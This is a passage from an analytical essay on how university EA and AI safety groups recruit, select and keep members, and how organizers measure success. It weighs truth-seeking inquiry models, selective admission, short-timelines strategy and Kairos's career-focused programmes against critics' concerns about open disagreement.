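*University groups as impact driven truth seeking teams*, the March 2024 post, proposed changing what an EA group is for. Its members would work like a small research team on the question of how to do the most good, with nobody assuming that the movement had already found the answer. They would:

- start with a course on comparing causes, philosophy and good reasoning;
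- hold regular debates about which problem is most pressing;
- research and present arguments themselves;
- keep shared documents of arguments for and against each cause;
- build spreadsheets that estimate, for example, how many years of healthy life a project would save.

The post accepts that some promising students would choose a cause that few effective altruists support, and counts this as a success if they reasoned well. The year before, Banerjee had similarly proposed writing fellowships in which students work through their own priorities.

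This model comes closest to addressing Hawking's criticism, because a team trying to answer a question benefits from someone who finds mistakes. An AI safety group could adopt it by asking how large the risk is and which kinds of work would reduce it.

The proposal's author called it a "rough untested idea" and wasn't sure that busy students would want to do so much work. One commenter had heard of early EA groups that worked this way, but warned that abstract discussion of causes can quickly put students off, or become an intellectual exercise that changes nobody's plans. The commenter also defended the standard course, in which three of the eight weeks already deal with principles and independent thinking. They suggested a "cause exploration hackathon", where students would propose new causes and quickly research them, and said that nobody yet had a really convincing example of the approach.

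Participants chose the topics for UBC's fortnightly discussion group, and six to nine people usually came. Their views differed so much that the organizers found it hard to keep everyone following the same discussion, and they now recommend holding socials instead. An inquiry group would have wanted that disagreement, but it would have needed shared reading and a facilitator who could turn the disagreement into an argument people could follow.

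### Choosing the subject first

UBC's leadership team had varied worries about AI, so they defined AI safety broadly and decided to welcome all of these concerns while emphasizing the catastrophic ones. Members who cared most about extinction were consistently outnumbered, which led to a "tug-of-war" over what to talk about. The founders later focused their programmes on extreme risks, but they aren't sure how well members took the change.

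They advise groups that want to work on catastrophic risks to start small, make large-scale risks part of the group's culture and only then expand. This is partly advice to be honest, because a student who cares about biased hiring software can see early on that the group has a different focus. But it also resembles Nikola's rule that newcomers should always be a minority among committed members, and it carries the same risk. A group can reasonably decide to discuss whether AI might cause a catastrophe, but if its founding members have also decided that the answer is yes, each newcomer who doubts it will be arguing against everyone else.

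### Selective admission and members-only events

Organizers supported selective admission because they thought it improved the quality of discussion groups. They preferred a minimum standard to a fixed acceptance rate, and liked application forms that take at least 15 minutes because less motivated students don't finish them. Even at 15 minutes, a student who is already worried about AI has more reason to finish the form than one who suspects the worry is exaggerated.

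Selectivity seems to depend largely on how many people apply. Georgia Tech's group accepted about a third of 244 applicants in autumn 2025 and about 77% of 115 the following spring. The organizers describe selection as noisy and say they turned away several great applicants in the autumn because they lacked capacity. They advise running more fellowships when there are enough promising applicants.

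Membership rules may matter more. Every organizer who voted in 2024 agreed that groups should be selective about members, offer members-only events and remove inactive members. Groups had restricted retreats, reading groups, research projects and some socials to members, who usually had to finish the introductory course first. This makes sense because people who know the basics can have better discussions without going over them every week, and retreats have limited space. But removing inactive members makes it impossible to half-join, the option that Hawking's friend felt EA didn't offer. Doubters who attend once a month would lose access to the conversations where their doubts could be most useful.

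When Khire and colleagues choose which fellows to invest in, they look for qualities such as clear thinking, awareness of uncertainty and the ability to change plans when the evidence changes. An organizer who applied these criteria would choose Alice over Bob. But they also observe that almost everyone in the group who is likely to stay in AI safety showed interest early. An organizer who relied mainly on early interest would choose Bob. Early interest may predict later careers partly because the keenest students got most of the organizers' time.

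### Short timelines

Fear that advanced AI will arrive soon adds to this pressure. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, written in early 2025 after a workshop for organizers in Berkeley, argues that recruits need to contribute before AI can do almost any remote job, because human safety researchers will be largely obsolete after that. It therefore recommends that groups prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years, approach professors, run selective training, and favor small gatherings of people who already know the subject well. It also recommends investing in AI governance, which it describes as quicker to learn.

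The strategy leaves little room for a first-year student who wants to spend a term deciding whether to worry about AI, though it does advise organizers to keep their groups running in case timelines are longer than expected. It also predicts that members will become distressed as AI advances, and suggests that emotional support could become a group's most important function. That support would be kind, but it would also make it harder to leave the group or disagree with it.

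A commenter thought the post overstated the case for graduate students, because people with little experience have often done some of the best work in AI safety. Another regretted much of the time they spent starting a club at college, because they believed their direct work had achieved far more.

When Kairos began, it expected its most promising early-career participants to take one to three years to have an impact, and it considered redirecting its efforts. By 2026, it had lowered that estimate to five to nine months and was putting more money into university groups. For campus organizers, "most promising" means roughly the top 30%. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, with more people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs for AI safety.

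This removes one reason to neglect undergraduates, but it makes Banerjee's criticism more pressing. He took months to reconsider his plans after his retreat, and someone who takes as long today may have left university by then.

### What organizers now hear about success

Current guidance measures success mainly by careers. Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026) says the programme aims to prepare organizers and their members for careers in the field. Kairos' *AI Safety Groups Resource Center*, a collection of articles for organizers, says its list of opportunities "kind of works in a funnel", starting with reading about AI safety, then a course, an internship and finally a full-time job. Kairos adapted some of the articles from work by Nikola Jurković of Harvard's AI safety group, who appears to be the Nikola behind the engagement growth model.

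Kairos counts about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programmes, which include research mentoring as well as group support. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff then checked each case. Kairos believes it caused many of these moves. It cites surveys from before and after its programmes and the fact that many of these people had not dealt with any other AI safety organization, but it gives no comparison group. The count is also open to Besceli's objection, because staff had to decide which employers were "mission-aligned", and a student who concluded that such an employer was making things worse would not appear as a success.

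On other points, Kairos has moved closer to what the critics wanted. It considers its workshops most useful for people who already know about AI safety but haven't yet acted on it, the group for whom a retreat is easiest to defend. It is also testing Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants that it calls "consent-first". People can see everything on their profile, add to it and opt out at any time. This largely answers Hawking's objection to secret records, since students can check whether doubts they mentioned in informal conversations have been recorded.

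UBC's founders advise new groups to define their goals precisely and track attendance and survey answers. They admit that their own goals were too vague because they never decided what would count as "really excited" about AI safety. Georgia Tech's retrospective reports applications, attendance and placements. None of this guidance includes measuring whether students can explain the best case against their own view, and CEA's 2024 targets for EA groups had a similar gap. Groups could easily add that question to a survey, but organizers can forget to send surveys, as Josh did when UBC's career survey was due to be repeated in the second term.
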